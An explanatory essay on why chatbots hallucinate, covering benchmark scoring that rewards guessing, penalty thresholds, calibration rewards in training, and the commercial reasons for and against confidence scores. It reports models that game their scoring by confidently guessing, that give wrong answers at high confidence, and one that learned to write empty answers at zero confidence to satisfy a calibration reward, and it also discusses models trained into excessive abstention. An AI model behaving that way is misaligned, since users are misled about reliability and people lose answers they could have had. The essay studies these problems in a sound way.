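The three best-known chatbot companies all publish general warnings about wrong answers. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that "Confidence isn't reliability" and advises users to verify quotations, data and technical information. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* acknowledges that Gemini can present false information as fact. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* warns that Claude can produce convincing quotations with no basis in fact. These warnings are accurate, but they apply equally to every answer, so they can't help a reader choose which answers to check.

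Chatbots also show sources. OpenAI recommends ChatGPT's web search for "current or niche information" and tells users to open the cited pages when accuracy matters. Gemini shows a Sources button below some answers. According to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, the button is missing when Gemini has provided no links. Its absence could serve as a crude warning, but only to readers who know to look for the button.

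Neither OpenAI's page nor Google's and Anthropic's help on wrong answers mentions a score for each answer. The closest feature was Gemini's double-check. In October 2024, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* described how users could have Google Search look for web content similar to, or different from, Gemini's statements. According to Microsoft's design example *Google Gemini*, the software then marked each statement green, orange or not at all, depending on how similar it was to the search results.

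The colours applied to single claims and needed no percentages, which avoided two of the problems above. But they measured whether a claim agreed with web content, not how likely it was to be right, and Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* warned that the web content might be inaccurate too. Web content about Percy Ludgate's machine, for example, is often inaccurate.

Google may have since dropped the feature. By May 2026, the title of its help page mentioned only related sources. Google's index still had a heading that began "Double-check", but the first article under it was the one on sources. Gemini users can still check whether a particular claim has support by reading the linked pages, if there are any.

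## What tests, training and the market reward

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use their help pages to warn users about wrong answers in general, although researchers have been testing confidence scores for individual answers for years. The tests that developers use to compare models may be part of the reason. In September 2025, four researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that most of these tests make guessing the best strategy. Two of them, Kalai and Vempala, had earlier derived the minimum error rate for rare facts.

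### When guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a question asks when a bell-ringing society first met, and a model's best guess has a 4% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.04 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model never gains by abstaining.

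Nine of the ten popular tests that OpenAI's researchers examined used this kind of marking. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Language models also mark some of the other nine, and they occasionally mark a convincing bluff as right.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own small models on SimpleQA. The last column follows from the other three:

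| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

A developer judging only by accuracy would prefer o4-mini, which gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. Unlike gpt-5-thinking-mini, the larger gpt-5-thinking rarely abstained. A third-party table, Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, lists it at 55% right and 40% wrong, which leaves only about 5% for abstentions.

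The mathematics proves that guessing maximises accuracy, but not that this is why chatbots guess. To support that claim, the researchers observe that developers use test scores to choose training data, algorithms and finished models. Their explanation is plausible, but other pressures also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate replies during post-training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. A developer could therefore correct every test and still train a model to sound confident.

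### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to include a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to subtract points for mistakes. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. If the test counted only accuracy, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.6.

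The next table also applies the penalties to the SimpleQA results above, per 100 questions. Neither model was told about the penalties, so these scores show only how the ranking depends on the marking.

| Threshold | Cost of a mistake | Expected score of a 60% guess | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 24 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | −51 | −4 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | −201 | −56 |
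| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −651 | −212 |

Any penalty of at least one point puts the cautious model well ahead, but a program that abstained every time would beat both. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, objected in remarks quoted by IBM Think that a model that always answers "I don't know" isn't useful either.

Many exams already subtract points for wrong answers. The proposal is new in that each question would state the penalty, and developers would add this rule to the tests they already use. If the penalty is not stated, a model that guesses freely will do better when it is low, and a cautious model will do better when it is high. Stating the penalty lets one model do well in both cases, for example by guessing in a pub quiz but holding back when a bell-ringing conductor is about to commit a band to a peal.

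In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of late 2025. They gave each model the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, then tried a safeguard in which the model answered twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The safeguard reduced mistakes but also accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected it.

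When the researchers stated the marking rule in each question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every threshold. The result at a threshold of zero is less impressive because abstaining would have been pointless there, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

All four models abstained more often at higher thresholds, so the rule did have an effect. But without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points. At the 75% threshold, where the penalty was 3 points, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it was told to answer only if it was more than 75% confident.

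### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also change how they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as the tests do.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $c$ with every answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual mark:

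$$\text{reward} = y - (c-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$q - \left[(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)\right] = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

Reporting the true chance removes the last term and leaves $q^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore scores highest by giving that answer and reporting its true chance of being right.

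Both parts of the reward are necessary. When rewarded for calibration alone, the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. If all the marks in the penalty scheme are multiplied by $1-t$, a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. A model with confidence $c$ answers whenever the threshold $t$ is below $c$. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is $c - c^2/2$ if it is right and $-c^2/2$ if it is wrong, exactly half of the reward above. In theory, then, a model trained to state honest confidence can use it to decide whether to answer at any threshold.

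Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs of text and asks the model to combine facts from them. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model would often lack what it needed. Then they tested it on subjects it hadn't trained on, including SimpleQA's obscure facts:

| Questions | Reward in training | Right | AUROC | Calibration error |
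|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | right or wrong | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | with Brier score | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| General trivia | right or wrong | 62% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| General trivia | with Brier score | 61% | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Obscure facts | right or wrong | 12% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Obscure facts | with Brier score | 12% | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Changing one line of the reward worked very well for HotpotQA and general trivia. The model's confidence, which had been useless, became informative, and its accuracy hardly changed.

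On obscure facts, the ordinary model had been practically certain of every answer, so a fall from 0.88 to 0.34 is a large improvement. But the new model was still far too confident, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Its Brier score was 0.24, worse than the 0.11 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 12%.

A separate model that the researchers trained to rate the answers did reach 0.11 on obscure facts, with a calibration error of only 0.06. On school maths, however, its calibration error was 0.63. Since 80% of the answers there were right, this is possible only if it rated most of them far too low. It seems to have given low ratings to answers to unfamiliar questions in general, which happened to be correct on SimpleQA.

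The choice of training questions also mattered. After training on maths with the same reward, the model's AUROC on obscure facts was 0.52 and its calibration error 0.54. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on new subjects often remains poor, and that the model may still give high confidence to contradictory answers. A 7-billion-parameter model knows far fewer rare facts than a current chatbot, so the exact figures won't apply to current chatbots.

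### Training a model to meet a target

Other researchers have trained models directly on the threshold rule, so that a user can ask for 90% accuracy and the model will either answer or abstain. Earlier attempts failed because the models behaved the same way whatever threshold the prompt contained. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., ByteDance, 2026) traced much of the problem to a routine step in training.

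Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is correct four times. With a threshold of 50%, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1. With a threshold of 90%, they get 1 and −9. The usual training method subtracts the average of the eight marks from each mark, then divides by their standard deviation. The average is 0 and the standard deviation 1 in the first case, and −4 and 5 in the second. The adjusted marks are 1 and −1 in both cases, so training penalizes mistakes no more heavily at 90% than at 50%.

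He and colleagues removed the division. Right and wrong answers then scored 5 and −5 at the higher threshold, but very high thresholds could dominate training and make it unstable. So they gradually shrank the marks for high thresholds during training, which doesn't change the point at which answering becomes worthwhile.

This partly worked. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. But even at the 90% target, nearly one in five of its answers was wrong. These figures are averages over eight sets of questions that mix school maths with obscure facts, and accuracy on the obscure facts alone could be quite different.

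*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes another difficulty: training can't reinforce abstention in a model that never writes "I don't know". If the model answers all eight times, a higher penalty for answering lowers all eight marks equally, and subtracting the average removes the change. The paper's reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive, although a separate program that chose which answers to show did help on trivia. On another set of questions, the program ranked answers better but still lost points overall, because the researchers had calibrated it on different questions.

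Training can also make models too cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could considerably reduce wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, especially in larger models. To discourage excessive caution, *Abstain-R1* (2026) subtracts a point when a model abstains on a question that has an answer, but does not penalise a wrong answer to that question. It rewards abstention only when the question can't be answered. This would be a bad rule for niche subjects. "When was the society founded?" has an answer, so the training would favour a made-up year over "I don't know".

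Developers could instead reward "I don't know" much earlier, while the model is learning to predict text. Vempala told IBM Think that this might make models worse overall, since researchers don't fully understand why the current method works so well.

### What OpenAI has committed itself to

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, states that indicating uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe this policy as a vague ranking that puts right answers first, no answer second and wrong answers last. The ranking can't serve as a target because it doesn't specify how many right answers are worth losing to avoid one wrong answer. Under it, either o4-mini or gpt-5-thinking-mini could be the better model.

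OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, two days after Nature published the paper by Kalai and colleagues. According to Live in the Future, the model had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, 57%, but when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. The paper's preprint had been out for seven months by then, so at least in this case, publishing the argument didn't stop the company from releasing a model that guesses.

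### Reasons not to publish a score

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, thinks the obstacle is commercial. In an essay for The Conversation, which Live Science also ran as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, he argued that the confidence threshold would reduce hallucinations but spoil the product. According to Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, he expected users to quickly get frustrated if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" even 30% of the time.

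This is conjecture, and the 30% is an illustration. A company could test it by comparing how many users return after an abstention and after a wrong answer. The objection also applies much more strongly to abstention than to a reliability score, because a chatbot with a score can still give its best guess. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which none of the confidence indicators significantly reduced trust compared with a plain answer. But each participant saw only one screenshot, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep using a chatbot that often displays 30%.

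Xing's second argument is about computing costs. In the version published by Stuff, he allows that cheaper hardware may make confidence checks more affordable, but expects them always to need much more computation than guessing. That is true of methods that generate ten extra answers, but much less true of a model trained to state its confidence. On HotpotQA, the model that Damani and colleagues trained this way averaged 249 tokens per response, compared with 92 after ordinary training. When they told it to skip the written analysis of its uncertainty, it used only 113, and its calibration error was 0.09, still far below the ordinary model's 0.37. Using 23% more tokens than the ordinary model is a real cost for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but not a prohibitive one.

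A company might also worry that customers would hold a published confidence score against it. If a chatbot displays 90% confidence on legal questions and a customer shows that only 60% of those answers are right, the customer has a much clearer complaint than if the chatbot had displayed only a general warning. How courts would treat such a score is uncertain, and a low one might even protect the company, since the company would have warned the user about that particular answer. Leaving the score out doesn't remove the risk. *New sources of inaccuracy* lists Air Canada's chatbot, which misled a customer, among the cases where hallucinations have already had consequences.

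A company has good reason to test its models on medicine and law and leave out bell ringing, mainly because a test takes as much work for a subject with a hundred users as for one with ten million. Estimating a model's accuracy on bell ringing to within five percentage points takes about 320 marked answers. If a ringer needs five minutes to mark each one, that is about 27 hours of work for every new model.

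### Reasons to publish one

Businesses that use chatbots for serious work would benefit from knowing their error rates. A law firm that knows which 10% of answers are doubtful can have a lawyer check those and save time on the rest. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that errors are still too common for such work and that there is a huge market for a solution. This is a commentator's opinion, and it doesn't establish what anyone would pay for a confidence score.

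Even if professional buyers do pay, bell ringers may not benefit. These buyers mostly ask about large, well-documented fields, where models already do best. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites one result in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on topics with a broad scientific consensus. When a company tests a model on those fields, the score may not hold for a hobby.

The other commercial argument is that trust lost on one subject spreads to others. A bell ringer who catches a chatbot inventing a method may stop asking it about tax. The evidence for this is partial. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people lost a good deal of trust when they learned that an answer was wrong, but the researchers didn't test whether they also trusted answers on other subjects less.

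Trust falls only when somebody discovers a mistake. Many users will recognise a wrong answer on a popular subject, but most never find out when the subject is niche, so the company loses little by leaving out a confidence score. Commercial pressure to provide scores is therefore likely to be weakest for the answers that most need them.

### Would better marking be enough?

The evidence only partly supports the idea that changing how answers are scored would make a model's confidence reliable everywhere, as it would if incentives were the whole problem. The gap between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini shows that developers can greatly reduce wrong answers with almost no loss of accuracy. The training experiments show that some models can state useful confidence when they are rewarded for it, but that ordinary training doesn't lead them to do so.

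The results on obscure facts suggest a different limit on what better marking can achieve. With an AUROC of 0.60, no threshold can pick out a large group of reliable answers. If a model is right 12% of the time and its confidence doesn't show which 12%, it should abstain on every question when the threshold is 75%. The new marking would then replace wrong answers with abstentions. This is better for a learner who can't check an answer, but it still doesn't give them a score for deciding which answers to use.

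The theory behind the grading argument also implies that no reward can teach a model which of 365 dates is someone's birthday if it has never seen the date. Kalai and colleagues consider the task of judging whether statements are true when half are true and half are random errors. They prove that a model trained only to predict text will produce errors at least about twice as often as it would misjudge such statements, provided it is calibrated and there are many more possible errors than truths. For birthdays missing from the training data, these judgments can only be guesses and are wrong half the time, so nearly every such birthday the model produces will be wrong.

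Abstaining requires less, because the model only has to detect that it doesn't have the date, and there is evidence that models often contain this information. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, comparing repeated answers separated true claims from false ones fairly well, even for people with little coverage online. LLaMA's internal representations were usually weaker when it made errors on unpopular subjects. The signal is therefore sometimes present, and the weak result for one small model on SimpleQA may partly reflect training on the wrong kind of question. Nobody seems to have trained a large current model with a calibration reward and tested it on a hobby like bell ringing.

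Web search doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI's researchers note that a test that counts only right answers still encourages guessing when the search finds nothing useful. *CalibraRL* (2026) examined a model that answered from retrieved documents and found a calibration error of 0.318, with many wrong answers given at above 80% confidence.

Better marking also requires someone or something to check the answers. For rows and leads, a program can produce as many marked questions as a developer wants. Without someone to mark questions on the history and conventions of ringing, the penalty can change a model's behaviour there only through training on other subjects, and the calibration results show that this carries over unevenly. The hardest mistakes to correct are those the model makes every time, such as naming bell 6 as the highest-pitched of six, because the model has no uncertainty for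 a reward to bring out. Its confidence will probably fall only if someone who knows that the answer is bell 1 adds that question, or a very similar one, to the training.
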